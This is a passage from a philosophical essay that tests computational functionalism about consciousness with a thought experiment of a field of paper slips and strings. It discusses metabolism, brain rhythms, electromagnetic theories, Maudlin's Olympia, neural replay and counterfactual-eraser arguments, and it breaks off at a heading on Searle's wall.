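The contrast is very old. Meincke (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Living Consciousness*, traces it to Aristotle, who thought that living things move because their souls are a source of movement, while non-living things move only when something else moves them. But a system's activity could be "its own" in at least five ways. The system might:

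- get its energy from inside itself;
- determine its own next state;
- stay active when nothing stimulates it;
- contain continuous physical processes, such as electrical rhythms, as well as separate signals between its parts;
- build and repair its own parts, as living things do through metabolism.

The builder can add these one at a time. If a critic still says the altered field feels nothing, he must have been objecting to something else.

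### Energy from outside

Suppose the builder puts a roof over the field and installs fans under it, with a generator and a tank of fuel. Everything that moves the slips is now inside the system, but the same catches open and the same slips turn over in the same order as before. It would be strange if a toothache began when the fans came on. It would be stranger still if the toothache depended on whether we counted the fans as part of the field, since that choice is up to us.

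The critic may reply that the fans still push the slips. The builder could then replace the fans with a clockwork spring on each slip, which turns the slip over when its catch opens. Once she has wound the springs, the field will run without outside help until they run down. This is closer to how a neuron works. Pumps in the cell's membrane move charged particles across it in advance, and when the neuron fires, channels open and let some of them rush back.

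A brain soon fails without a steady supply of blood. In 1943 Ralph Rossen, Herman Kabat and John Anderson reported inflating a cuff around the necks of healthy young men to cut off the blood to their brains. The men lost consciousness in about seven seconds on average. A brain makes up about 2 per cent of a person's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, nearly all of which arrives in the blood as glucose and oxygen.

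In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) argues that only living things are conscious, but he also stresses that living things maintain their order by turning fuel into waste. Animals get their energy from food, so if a conscious system had to supply its own energy, no animal would be conscious. Nor does a conscious system have to find its own fuel, since hospital patients fed glucose through a drip can feel pain. This answers a critic who might say that animals differ from the network because they find their food, whereas the wind simply arrives.

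### What the wind determines

The wind may still seem to be in charge of the field, as it is of a wind chime. But a church organ also needs moving air, and the air doesn't choose the tune. It sounds whichever pipes are open. The wired field works the same way, because its strings settle which slips turn. It already determines its own next state, so the builder doesn't have to change anything to meet this demand. (The chance field, where gusts happen to turn the right slips, fails to meet it.)

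The field would need a little extra machinery to regulate itself, as a human body does when it keeps its temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Without it, a hurricane would force the catches and a calm would stop everything. Eighteenth-century millwrights dealt with a similar problem by fitting governors, spinning weights that adjusted the machinery when the wind changed. The builder can put shutters around the field that close as the wind rises, and draw on energy stored in springs when it drops. This won't protect the field against everything, but the body's regulation doesn't fully protect a person either, since a blow to the head can still knock them out.

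Living cells also work under constant buffeting, for which Godfrey-Smith borrows the phrase "molecular storm" in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*. Water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second, and the cell's working parts face forces much stronger than any they can exert. These parts work by nudging the random motion in useful directions, which requires fuel because random motion can't do useful work by itself. Similarly, a string in the field is too weak to lift a slip, but it can determine whether the wind does.

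Godfrey-Smith would resist the comparison because he thinks large machines are a poor model for living matter, and that such complex, spontaneous processes occur only at a scale of millionths of a millimetre. He may be right about both, but stronger forces also push the parts of a brain about, so being driven by the wind can't be what makes the field different.

### Activity without input

The field as built has one real defect. If every slip is down, no string is taut, so no catch will open however hard the wind blows. Loops of slips keep going once something starts them, but can't start themselves.

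Brain tissue can become active without neural signals from outside. In 2000 Igor Timofeev and colleagues reported experiments on anaesthetised cats in which they cut small slabs of cortex, the brain's outer layer, free from the surrounding tissue, so that no neural signals could reach them from the rest of the brain. Slabs of 10 by 6 millimetres fell silent for up to a minute at a time, but then burst into activity. Slabs of 30 by 20 millimetres produced a slow rhythm nearly as regular as that of intact cortex. In the researchers' model, synapses release tiny amounts of transmitter at random, and occasionally these add up to enough to make a neuron fire. A larger slab has more neurons in which this can happen.

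Signals from the senses seem to alter this activity more than they create it. József Fiser, Chiayu Chiu and Michael Weliky (2004) recorded from the visual cortex of awake ferrets in darkness and while the animals watched films of natural scenes or random noise. What the ferrets saw only slightly changed the correlations between firing at different places. The neurologist Marcus Raichle estimated in 2006 that dealing with momentary events may take as little as 0.5 to 1 per cent of the brain's energy, while communication among neurons and their supporting cells takes 60 to 80 per cent. These percentages suggest that a brain is busy before anything stimulates it, though they don't measure how important the events are, since steering a lorry also takes far less energy than moving it.

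The builder can give the field the same ability by adding slips with *k* = 0. The number of taut strings is always at least zero, so such a slip flips at every step without being pulled. For less regular firing, she can attach a clockwork shaker in which a loose ball rattles about and occasionally knocks a catch open. How often a neuron fires without input is part of what it does, so a field that copied the brain's whole causal organisation would already include this firing. Functionalists can therefore accept the demand for spontaneous activity without changing their view.

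One might still question whether experience requires spontaneous activity. Such activity isn't enough for consciousness, since it continues in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia. Some cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, also fire dozens of times a second without stimulation, yet doctors have found conscious people who have no cerebellum.

Unprompted activity may not be necessary for consciousness either. Suppose surgeons prevented every unprompted firing in a dreamer's brain and used tiny electrodes to make the same neurons fire at the same moments. Everything else in the brain would work as usual. The activity would now depend on prompts from outside, but it is hard to see why the dream should stop.

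### A different computation, or something else

So far, the builder has either left the field's computation unchanged or made it more like the brain's. The demands for continuous processes and self-maintenance could be a more serious problem for computational functionalism, depending on whether the critic wants a different computation or something that no computation can supply.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2025, separates these demands by sorting fourteen objections to conscious digital computers into three levels distinguished by the neuroscientist David Marr. An objection may concern which outputs follow from which inputs, the step-by-step method that produces the outputs, or the physical structure that carries out the method. The paper also grades each objection by its force. Some would show only that consciousness depends on more than computation,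 some that a conscious digital computer is unlikely, and some that it is impossible.

Timing is part of how a computation is carried out. If experience depends on two signals arriving at the same moment, computational functionalism as usually stated is false, since a computation fixes only the order of its steps. But *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* argues that this requirement conflicts only with the theory's usual wording, not its central idea, because a functionalist can include timing in the description of the computation. The builder would then adjust the strings so that signals that arrive together in the brain also arrive together in the field.

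The classification puts analogue processing at the same level but gives it much greater force. An analogue device works with quantities that vary smoothly. If consciousness needs such a device, no digital computer can be conscious, but the field still could be. Its strings are digital only because the builder made them either taut or slack, and she could instead use elastic strings, whose pull varies smoothly.

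Objections about physical structure are more serious for the theory. If pain requires an actual electric field, the builder can't supply one by revising the rules the slips follow.

### Rhythms and electric fields

Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, distinguishes two kinds of brain activity. Neurons fire, making other neurons more or less likely to fire. Charged particles also move back and forth across cell membranes over large areas, in slower rhythms that electrodes on the scalp can detect. The firing and the rhythms affect each other, but he thinks they are partly distinct, and he suspects that consciousness depends on both.

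Many neuroscientists regard the rhythms as a by-product, and Godfrey-Smith compares this view to treating them as the hum of an old computer. A hum makes no difference to a calculation. Electric fields in the brain do seem to make a difference to the firing of neurons, at least in slices of tissue:

| Experiment | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Flavio Fröhlich and David McCormick, 2010 | Applied weak electric fields to slices of ferret cortex | Fields that mimicked the tissue's own strengthened its slow rhythm, and fields that opposed them weakened it |
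| Costas Anastassiou and colleagues, 2011 | Applied weak fields to slices of rat cortex and recorded with up to 12 electrodes | The voltage across a cell's membrane changed by less than 0.5 millivolts, but firing fell into step with the field, especially when it fluctuated fewer than 8 times a second |
| Chia-Chu Chiang and colleagues, 2019 | Followed slow waves through slices of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory | The waves travelled at about 10 centimetres a second without help from synapses, and could cross a complete cut if the two pieces lay close together |

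The change of half a millivolt is small, since a resting neuron typically needs a change of 15 millivolts or more to fire. But it can be enough to set off a neuron that is already about to fire. These results make it hard to dismiss the fields as a by-product with no effect on neurons. However, slices of tissue in a dish presumably feel nothing, so the results don't show that the fields have anything to do with experience.

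Research on living animals is a little more relevant to that question. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) describes an experiment by Martyna Grabowska and colleagues on fruit flies, whose brains have about 200,000 neurons. The researchers showed each fly two objects that flickered at different rates, so they could tell from its brain activity which one it was attending to. Flies usually prefer the larger object. When the researchers made the smaller object more attractive by using light to switch on a reward circuit, the flies attended to it more often. Its flicker also became linked in timing to a rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles a second in the fly's brain.

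This shows that attention and the rhythm go together, not that the rhythm produces attention. Godfrey-Smith concedes that altering the rhythm directly would be more convincing. He mentions some recent research in which people's memory improved when a device on the scalp made one of their slow rhythms more synchronised. But modern electric lights expose us to flickers at many frequencies, which might well disturb the brain's rhythms. Block reasonably asked him why, if the rhythms matter so much, the lights don't have obvious effects on experience. Godfrey-Smith doesn't claim to have an answer.

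He also argues from what experience is like. While you attend to a conversation, your mood, a tired back and the noise of traffic can all affect how things feel. He thinks a brain-wide rhythm is the right sort of thing to explain this, because many influences alter it at once. But the firing of billions of neurons also responds to many influences at once, so the argument gives little reason to prefer rhythms.

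### Giving the field a rhythm

The builder can add rhythms in two ways. She can *represent* them by laying out extra slips whose positions record the strength of the electric field at each place in the brain, with strings that make nearby catches slightly easier or harder to open. Or she can give the windy field a rhythm of its own by stretching an elastic net beneath the slips, so that each flip tugs on the net and the net's tension affects nearby catches. Waves then spread through the net across the whole country, changing which slips flip and being changed by those flips.

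A computational functionalist will say that the extra slips are enough, since they add the missing influences to the causal organisation. Godfrey-Smith will disagree, because a machine can calculate a rhythm without having one. But he allows that artificial hardware with suitable rhythms of its own might be conscious, even if it wasn't alive. He would want something in it to resemble cell membranes, and a net with the right shape and stretch might meet that requirement. If it did, a field of paper could be in pain even though computational functionalism was false.

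He needs to explain why the net is better than the slips. The extra slips do more than calculate, because they open and close catches just as the brain's electric field promotes or prevents firing. But they lack a single medium through which the influence spreads smoothly. Perhaps experience needs such a medium, but neither the slices nor the flies show that it does.

The builder's copy will be inexact in any case. Godfrey-Smith argues that nothing could be a *perfect* functional duplicate of a brain, because systems can only be more or less alike in what they do. A substitute neuron that fires a millisecond late already behaves differently from the original. In the series of replacements that Chalmers describes, such differences would accumulate, so we can't assume that the person's experience would stay the same.

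When Godfrey-Smith presented this argument at a talk, Chalmers replied that brains are noisy, so the same neuron could have responded slightly differently anyway. He argued that a substitute is good enough if its response falls within the neuron's normal range. Godfrey-Smith answered that the noise is part of how living systems work, and that neurons change with use, so small differences will compound.

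The differences between an inexact field and the brain it copied will probably grow, but that doesn't mean that experience will fade. If somebody nudges a sleeper, she may dream about a boat instead of a train, and an hour later her brain may be in a quite different state from the one it would otherwise have reached, but she still dreams. The field could likewise drift away from the brain without becoming any less conscious. To show that the differences threaten experience, Godfrey-Smith has to rely on his claim that rhythms or other biological processes matter.

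### Electromagnetic theories

Some theories have a stricter requirement. Johnjoe McFadden holds that the conscious mind is located in the brain's electromagnetic field, so he would not accept the elastic net as conscious. He thinks this explains how we experience an object's colour, shape and position together, because a field is a single thing, unlike a group of neurons. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* places theories of this kind at the level of physical structure and assigns them the greatest force, because McFadden predicts that conventional computers will never be conscious.

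Kitchener and Hales (2022), in *What Neuroscientists Think, and Don't Think, About Consciousness*, argue that the search for consciousness should start with electromagnetic fields, because these fields make up nearly everything at the scale of atoms and above. On their view, neurons, synapses and chemical reactions are all patterns in these fields, so whatever produces experience must be one too.

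But this is just as true of paper and string. Kitchener and Hales say that the pancreas and a lump of rock also consist of electromagnetic fields, and that the brain differs in how its fields are arranged. They admit that physics doesn't yet explain which arrangements produce experience, or why any of them do. So the network of strings and slips also consists of electromagnetic fields, and at most lacks the right arrangement of them.

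The builder could try to supply the pattern by having each slip move a charged plate or a magnet as it turned. The system could then, in principle, produce an enlarged version of the brain's electromagnetic field, which would in turn affect the catches. An electromagnetic theorist might have no objection left, unless he thinks the field's size or speed matters. A computational functionalist would consider the plates and magnets unnecessary for consciousness.

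A single electromagnetic field also doesn't make it easy to say where a mind ends. The brain's field spreads beyond the skull and merges with fields from elsewhere. A hospital scanner surrounds a patient's head with a magnetic field tens of thousands of times stronger than the earth's, usually with no obvious effect on the patient's mind. McFadden can reply that a steady magnetic field needn't disturb the fluctuating pattern that matters. But then the pattern, rather than the field, makes a mind one thing, and he has to explain what determines where the pattern ends.

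### Metabolism

Self-maintenance is the most demanding of the five senses. Seth calls his view biological naturalism, by which he means that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He admits that the case for it isn't watertight. Part of it runs roughly as follows:

1. What we perceive is the brain's best guess about the causes of the signals it receives.
2. Some of these guesses concern the inside of the body. They serve mainly to keep its condition within safe limits, and experiences of emotion and mood may depend on them.
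3. Regulation of this kind goes all the way down, because every cell, including every neuron, is constantly maintaining itself.
4. So there is no clear boundary between the processes behind experience and the living material in which they occur.

Seth supports the third step with research suggesting that some neurons fire partly to prevent damaging chemicals from building up inside them. If so, the same firing both sends a signal and protects the cell. Seth calls self-production "autopoiesis". A cell is autopoietic because it keeps producing its own parts and maintaining the boundary around them, whereas a car factory makes cars but not itself.

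A functionalist can accept most of this as an account of human beings. In the wired field, some slips would correspond to the dreamer's guesses about her heartbeat and would affect the other slips as those guesses affect the rest of her brain. It is harder to get from the fourth step to a claim about everything that could be conscious. A bird's feathers keep it warm and help it fly, but an aeroplane can fly without being warm. Evolution can make two functions inseparable in an animal even though one could occur without the other in something else.

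There is also some evidence that thinking can continue for a while when much of a brain's self-production stops. In the 1960s Samuel Barondes and Harry Cohen gave mice drugs that blocked more than 90 per cent of protein production in the brain. The mice could still learn a simple maze, though they forgot it within hours. This doesn't refute Seth, because other parts of metabolism continued, including the pumps that allow neurons to fire. But it suggests that rebuilding the brain's parts helps a mind to last and remember, and may not be needed for what the mind is doing at the moment.

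The builder can make the field maintain itself anyway. Some slips work rollers that twist grass into new string to replace worn lengths. Others press pulp into new slips or repair the rollers and presses. Eventually the field makes all its own parts and grows a hedge around itself, which it trims and replants. Seth says living things need not be based on carbon, so he could count this field as alive. For him, that would remove one obstacle to its being conscious without proving that it was, because he doesn't think all living things are conscious. He would still consider the original wired field unconscious.

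*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* places theories that make self-production essential at the level of physical structure, but gives them the least force. They imply that computation isn't enough for consciousness, but don't necessarily rule out a conscious digital machine. The self-repairing field fits this classification. If it is conscious and the original field isn't, computational functionalism is false, but a broader functionalism could add self-repair to the roles that matter. Seth comes close to accepting this. He allows that apparently intrinsic properties of living matter may turn out to be organisation at a finer scale, and says that life would still matter if so.

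Godfrey-Smith connects metabolism with mind in a different way, by asking what a visitor would see in Leibniz's mill if it were a living cell. The visitor would see a storm of molecules, whose charge and shape steer them in useful directions, rather than a set of parts pushing on one another. He thinks this makes it less obvious that nothing physical could explain a perception. This is a fair point, but it weakens an intuition against materialism without showing that experience needs the storm. Alex Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, argues that Godfrey-Smith's account fails to make sense of subjective experience, largely because of the nature of metabolism and the way it divides into modules.

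### What occurs and what is needed

A brain is pink and wet, has electrical rhythms, rebuilds its cells and makes its own molecules. We can't tell from any of these facts alone what consciousness requires. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel argues that critics who appeal to biology usually must show both that some feature is necessary for consciousness and that computers could not realistically have it.

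Schwitzgebel divides these critics into two groups. Some think that without the right biology a machine could never match the broad abilities of a conscious animal, such as flexible learning or finding its way around. This objection doesn't apply to the wired field, because the scenario stipulates that the field matches a brain in these respects. Others think a machine could match all those abilities and still feel nothing, because it lacked some fine-grained process. Schwitzgebel replies that consciousness would then play a surprisingly small part in psychology, since two systems could learn, plan and talk about themselves equally well although only one had experiences. He doesn't rule this out, but thinks the critic has to argue for it.

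It is hard to imagine an experiment that would help him. Suppose researchers could switch off the electric fields in a volunteer's brain and leave everything else running. If her neurons then fired differently, the functionalist could add the fields' influence to the copy. If they fired exactly as before, she would be in Joe's position and would report the same toothache whether or not she still felt it.

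## The right sequence of states without the right causes

In the chance field, the strings have been cut, and gusts of wind happen to turn the slips in the same sequence as in the wired field. If the wired field has a toothache for a second, it isn't obvious whether the chance field has one too.

The answer depends on what it takes to have a toothache. Suppose slip B's only string comes from slip A. In the wired field, A flips and, through the string, causes B to flip a step later. If A had stayed down, B would have stayed down too. In the chance field, the slips flip in the same order, but A's flip doesn't cause B's, and B might have flipped even if A had stayed down. The order, the causal link and the counterfactual dependence usually occur together in brains and ordinary machines, so it is hard to say which of them matters. Philosophers and neuroscientists have therefore imagined systems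 that separate them.

### The laziest conscious machine

In 1989 Maudlin asked how little a machine could do and still be conscious, if a computational theory of consciousness were true. He argued that three principles can't all be right:

1. *Sufficiency.* Anything that runs a certain program on a certain input has a toothache while it does so.
2. *Necessity.* Nothing has a toothache unless it is carrying out some nontrivial computation.
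3. *Supervenience.* What a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity in that period, so an inert object that doesn't interact with it can make no difference.

A computational theorist needs the first two. The third is not part of the theory, but it is hard to give up because toothaches happen at definite times, and stimulating part of a brain produces a sensation then and there.

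Maudlin begins with a clockwork computer called Klara, whose memory is a row of water troughs. A full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. Klara goes from trough to trough, tests the water with a float, and fills or drains the trough as the program requires. Suppose we know exactly what Klara does during one toothache. Maudlin uses this knowledge to build another machine, Olympia:

1. He rearranges the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them. If Klara returns to a trough, he puts a second trough at the later place and joins the two with a pipe.
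2. He replaces Klara with an arm that travels along the row, filling and emptying troughs as Klara did. The arm never tests the water, and would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained.
3. He adds a float at each trough, already at the level the water will have when the arm arrives. At any other level the float would move and pull a chain.
4. He runs each chain to a spare copy of Klara, which a block of wood holds in the state that Klara reached at that step. A pull on the chain would remove the block, stop the arm and let the copy take over.

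The arm alone ignores its input, so by the necessity principle it has no toothache. With the floats and copies in place, the whole machine would respond to any contents of the troughs just as Klara would, so it runs Klara's program. By the sufficiency principle, Olympia has a toothache. But on the original input no float moves, the chains hang slack and the copies stand still, while the arm does exactly what it did before. By the supervenience principle, adding the motionless machinery can't have produced a toothache.

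The builder of the field can do the same with slips. She records the thousand steps that make up one second of the dreamer's thought in the wired field, then cuts the strings. She replaces them with a huge pegged drum, like the one in a musical box, that opens the right catches at each step. Slip A still flips before slip B, but the drum now causes both flips.

Next she lays out a thousand spare wired fields, one for each step, with the slips in their recorded positions and the catches clamped. These would cover 86 million square kilometres, more than half the land on earth. As the drum turns, it now also puts a feeler wherever a slip should not be. If a slip were out of place, it would touch its feeler, and chains would then stop the drum, move the matching slip in the spare field for that step and release the clamps. The spare field would carry on as the original wired field would have.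 So it is again true that if A had stayed down, B would have too, although this would now happen in a different field.

Maudlin considers two changes to the machine. In the first, he hangs a strip of metal between the gears of each spare Klara, without touching them, so that the copy would jam if anything released it. Olympia then no longer runs the program, so the strips have apparently stopped the toothache without affecting anything. In the second, he lets the chains rust until they would snap if a float pulled them. A functionalist may say that the toothache would fade gradually, because the chains won't all weaken on the same day. But a gradual fade is just as odd, since none of the chains ever moves.

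Maudlin uses a pinball table to reply to the possible objection that the machine's physical activity must be different if what it would have done is different. If somebody removes a few pins that the ball never goes near, the ball takes the same path for the same reasons, and the only change is in what would have happened to a ball on another path.

Others deny that Olympia computes. According to *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991), the input to a computation must be an active cause of what the machine does, and the water in Olympia's troughs is not. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, argues that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations. If either reply is right, a theory of consciousness can still be called computational, but it must specify more about how a machine gets from one state to the next than a list of states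 and transitions does. Maudlin would accept much of this, since his target is the claim that having the right program is enough for consciousness. He thinks it far more plausible that experience depends on the causal structure actually at work.

### Replaying a brain

The neuroscientists Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) consider the question for a living brain in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* They start from the hypothesis that neurons firing causes consciousness. They imagine recording every neuron in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to say so, and then changing her brain in three stages.

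In the first, they play the recording back into the same neurons using a voltage clamp, a laboratory device that holds a cell's voltage at a value the experimenter chooses. The clamp overrides everything a neuron receives from its neighbours, so neuron *a* still fires just before neuron *b* but no longer makes *b* fire. The woman presses the button because the clamp also drives the neurons that move her finger.

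Next, they use light to block every synapse in her brain. The neurons can no longer influence one another, but the replay keeps them firing as before. Finally, surgeons cut out her visual cortex, first leaving it in place and then taking it away, while the replay continues in both parts of her brain. If she still sees green, further cuts shouldn't matter either, and the end result is a conscious person whose neurons are scattered around the world.

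The team goes through a number of theories and works out what each implies. The table gives some of their verdicts.

| Theory | What consciousness depends on | Replay | Synapses blocked | Visual cortex removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crick and Koch's theory | Firing of particular neurons | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious |
| Recurrent processing theory | Feedback between areas of the cortex | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious |
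| Global workspace theory | Broadcasting of information across the brain | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Electromagnetic theories | The brain's electromagnetic field | Conscious | Conscious | May change |
| Integrated information theory | The power of the parts to affect one another | Not conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious |

Searle's view doesn't settle whether the woman is conscious during the replay, because he doesn't say which of the brain's causal powers produce consciousness. If signals passing along nerve fibres produce it, she remains conscious, since her fibres still carry signals.

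Some of these verdicts can be challenged. Gidon and colleagues reason that feedback matters in recurrent processing theory only because it makes certain neurons fire, which a clamp can do just as well. But "feedback" means that one area affects another, and during the replay none does. Likewise, global workspace theory requires information to be broadcast to other areas, and nothing is broadcast to them if their activity doesn't depend on the signal. Supporters of either theory can say that the woman loses consciousness at the first stage, and that this follows from their theory as it stands, without a clause added to avoid an awkward result. Computational theorists can say this too. Maudlin made the point about Zuboff's scattered brain, where neuron *b* would have fired whatever *a* did, so the neurons no longer ran the brain's program.

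The team also asks why a brain should differ from other organs. If someone recorded the activity of a beating heart's muscle cells and replayed it in them, the heart would still pump blood. Pumping is an effect on the blood, so it doesn't matter what makes the cells contract. But if experience depends on what neurons do to one another, replaying a brain's activity in the same way might not produce experience.

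Electrodes in the visual cortex already let some blind people see, and even see colours, so driving neurons from outside doesn't always prevent experience. Gidon and colleagues suggest that if the links between neurons matter, there should be a limit to how much of the brain electrodes can control before adding more makes vision worse. An experiment to find that limit might not settle the question, because if the replay sent the usual signals from the visual cortex to the rest of the brain, the patient would report a vivid green whether or not the experience had faded.

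### Dust

A functionalist could accept that the woman sees green at every stage. The right sequence of states would then be enough for experience, and a field of strings and paper slips that went through that sequence by chance could have a toothache.

Schwitzgebel has set out an argument he calls the dust hypothesis, after an idea in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. If it doesn't matter what a mind is made of, it presumably doesn't matter if its parts are far apart. Gaps in time shouldn't matter either, since somebody who existed for only one second in every ten might not notice the other nine. Perhaps a mind's states could even occur in the wrong order by our clocks, as long as the mind experienced them in the right order. A mind also doesn't seem to need contact with its surroundings, because a brain in a vat could have experiences. So if something functionally equivalent to each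 state of your mind occurs somewhere, at some time, there is another mind just like yours. In a large and varied enough universe, all of those states will occur many times, so such a universe is full of scattered copies of you and of people you might have been.

On this view, the first arrangement of the slips could occur in one country this afternoon and the second among leaves on another planet a million years ago, and together they would be a moment of toothache. Schwitzgebel looks for a step in the argument to reject. We could doubt that the universe is large enough, but it would be strange if a theory of consciousness avoided this result only because the universe was too small. A better step to reject is the assumption that the states needn't cause one another.

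Schwitzgebel is reluctant to stop there. Suppose that you are destroyed and, purely by chance, an exact duplicate of you appears elsewhere at the same moment. Your train of thought may seem to continue, although nothing in your brain caused the duplicate's thoughts. This case differs from the chance field because neurons set one another off in the usual way before and after the jump, and chance accounts only for the link between the two periods. In the field, chance has to account for what every slip does at every step, so there are no periods of ordinary causation for it to link.

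Accepting the dust theory also means giving up most of mainstream functionalism. If a brain's states would still give rise to consciousness when scattered at random through space and time, then how the parts of the brain affect one another is irrelevant to consciousness.

### Projectors and guards

Many functionalists rule out the chance field by requiring the right counterfactuals as well as the right sequence.

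Muhlestein (2013), in *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness*, tests this requirement with Woody, a computer copy of a man's brain. Woody runs on an enormous grid of cells, each with a lamp and some light sensors. A cell's lamp comes on if exactly three of the eight neighbouring lamps are lit, stays as it was if exactly two are lit, and otherwise goes off. Experimenters supply the signals for the smell of roses and ask Woody whether he is conscious and can smell anything. He says he is conscious and smells a lovely rose. His random numbers come from a stored list, so if the experimenters reset the grid and ask again, every lamp does the same as before.

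Muhlestein now has them film the lamps, reset the grid and project the film onto it during the next run. The light falls only on lamps that are already lit, so the run goes as before. But some of the projected light scatters into the sensors of nearby cells, so they would register "on" even if one of those lamps had been off. This removes the counterfactuals, so on this view Woody should no longer be conscious.

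Woody's consciousness should come back if somebody adds a device that would switch off the projector as soon as the input changed, or even if the experimenters promise to switch it off before they change the input. In the second case, Woody would be conscious only to the extent that they keep their promises. Muhlestein finds this so implausible that he would rather give up computationalism.

The projector does have an effect, because it adds light. Muhlestein suggests dimming the lamps so that the total light stays the same, but then the film is partly responsible for what the sensors detect. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) describe a cleaner case in *Does neural computation feel like something?*. They simulated a network of five neurons with two inputs. A green light switched on both inputs, and all five neurons fired. A red or blue light switched on only one input, and one neuron fired. They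 recorded the response to green and programmed a simulated clamp to correct any neuron that departed from the recording.

When they showed the network red, the clamp supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired. When they showed it green, the clamp had nothing to correct and injected no current. The neurons set one another off just as they would have without the clamp. But with the clamp on, the network could not have responded differently to another colour. The researchers call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser". Nobody thinks that five simulated neurons see green, but one could in principle fit an eraser to any system.

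In the field, the builder can fit a guard beside each slip, ready to push it back if it ever departs from the recording. No slip does, so the guards touch nothing and the strings do all the work. We now have systems in which the sequence, the causes and the counterfactuals come apart:

| System | Right sequence of flips | Slips make one another flip | Would have responded rightly to a change |
|---|---|---|---|
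| Wired field | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wired field with guards | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drum field with spares | Yes | No | Yes |
| Drum field alone | Yes | No | No |
| Chance field | Yes | No | No |

Anyone who treats the last column as decisive has to say that guards that touch nothing can end a toothache, and that spare fields that never move can start one. Supporters of integrated information theory accept something similar. Gidon and colleagues think the eraser would greatly reduce the network's integrated information, but they don't see this as a contradiction in the theory, which is about what a system *is*, not what it happens to be doing. On this theory, a brain whose neurons were all silent could be highly conscious, provided they could still affect one another.

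Brette objects with an example about colour. A person whose colour-sensitive neurons are silent sees a picture as grey. On the theory, a person who has lost those neurons has no experience of colour, not even of its absence, because the neurons could not have been in any other state. Now suppose an experimenter silences healthy neurons by cooling them for a random length of time. Brette says the theory counts this person as conscious of colour, since the neurons could have been active at any moment. The person's experience would then depend on something that leaves no trace in the person.

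Idle parts matter to many properties that depend largely on what something could do. A fire door can be fireproof for fifty years without a fire, and a person can be intelligent while asleep. But a toothache, as Maudlin points out, is an event, and it is much harder to see how a toothache this afternoon could depend on a chain that would have pulled if something else had happened.

### Causes in use

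The remaining choice is to require that each state actually cause the next in the right way. In *A new light on computation*, the blogger Peter (2012) recalls once holding this view and warns that counterfactuals are a "metaphysical and logical minefield". This requirement gives sensible answers about the odd cases: Woody's experience doesn't depend on anyone's promises, the guarded field has a toothache if the wired field does, and the drum field has no toothache, with or without its thousand spares.

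A functionalist can say this without giving up counterfactuals altogether. A string that pulls on a catch is a working part, and it would have stayed slack if the slip at the other end had stayed down. The guards don't alter the string, any more than foam packing alters the glass inside it. The flips have to come about through parts that have these dispositions. Colin Klein defended a version of this idea in 2008, arguing that a computation consists in the exercise of a system's dispositions, so structure that a run doesn't use is no part of that run.

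Gary Bartlett replied in 2012 that Klein's proposal still leaves computational theories with a dilemma. If a computer does not have to be sensitive to its input, then a rock or a pail of water can count as computing whatever a mind computes. If it does have to be sensitive, experience seems to depend on more than physical activity.

The dilemma arises for the field if the builder removes everything the toothache doesn't use, namely each slip that will stay down for the whole second and each string that will stay slack. The remaining slips flip as before and still make one another flip. But if anything disturbed the pruned field, it would depart badly from the brain's computation. If the pruned field has no toothache, the toothache must have depended on strings that never tightened. If it does have one, a system can be conscious even though it can carry out the brain's computation in only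 a few circumstances.

The functionalist does better to say that the pruned field has a toothache. The field isn't much like a pail of water, because a great many of its slips need two taut strings and have just two, so they would still have stayed down if either string had been slack. But this answer is a concession, because the pruned field doesn't strictly implement the whole computation. Functionalism becomes a claim about the causal process during an experience, which is roughly the view Maudlin thought functionalists should end up with.

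It also leaves a vague boundary. The builder could replace the strings with pegs on the drum, one at a time, until the drum did everything. The slips would flip in the same order throughout, so the dreamer would never seem to notice a change. This looks like the case of Joe, whose neurons were replaced with silicon, and a functionalist who thought Joe couldn't lose his experience must now explain how the dreamer loses hers. He can reply that Joe kept his causal organisation and went on thinking clearly, whereas the dreamer gradually loses her causal organisation as the drum takes over her thinking. That is a fair answer if the builder starts with the slips that correspond to her thoughts. But if the builder starts with those that correspond to her pain, the dreamer will for a while think as well as ever about a toothache that comes entirely from the drum. Perhaps she still feels it because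 the rest of the network responds normally, as blind people see lights that come from electrodes.

However we settle such cases, the chance field doesn't support the claim that the wired field isn't conscious. The best reasons for thinking that the chance field feels nothing are that its slips don't affect one another and wouldn't have responded to a change. In the wired field, the slips do affect one another and would have responded. If the sequence of flips were enough for consciousness, both fields would be conscious. The fields differ in the same way that a woman watching a green light differs from the same woman under the clamp. A critic may still feel that the two fields are equally mindless, but an onlooker couldn't tell the woman's two situations apart either.

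## Whether computation exists only for an observer

In the mapped field, the slips blow about anyhow, and only an observer's key pairs their arrangements with the dreamer's brain states. Anyone who holds the key can read a toothache from the slips, but it is hard to believe that anything hurts. A critic may say that every computer is really in this position, because nothing computes unless somebody interprets it as computing:

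1. Whether a system is conscious is a fact about the system itself and doesn't depend on how anyone interprets it.
2. Whether a system carries out a computation does depend on how someone interprets it.
3. So carrying out a computation can't be what makes a system conscious.

A piece of paper may be worth ten pounds only because people treat it as money, so its value can't make it burn. If computation depends on observers in the same way, it can't make a tooth hurt. A functionalist might suggest that the dreamer interprets her own brain, but interpreting requires a mind, and on his theory she has no mind until her brain is already computing something. Few people would deny the first premise, about pain, so he has to attack the second.

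### Searle's wall

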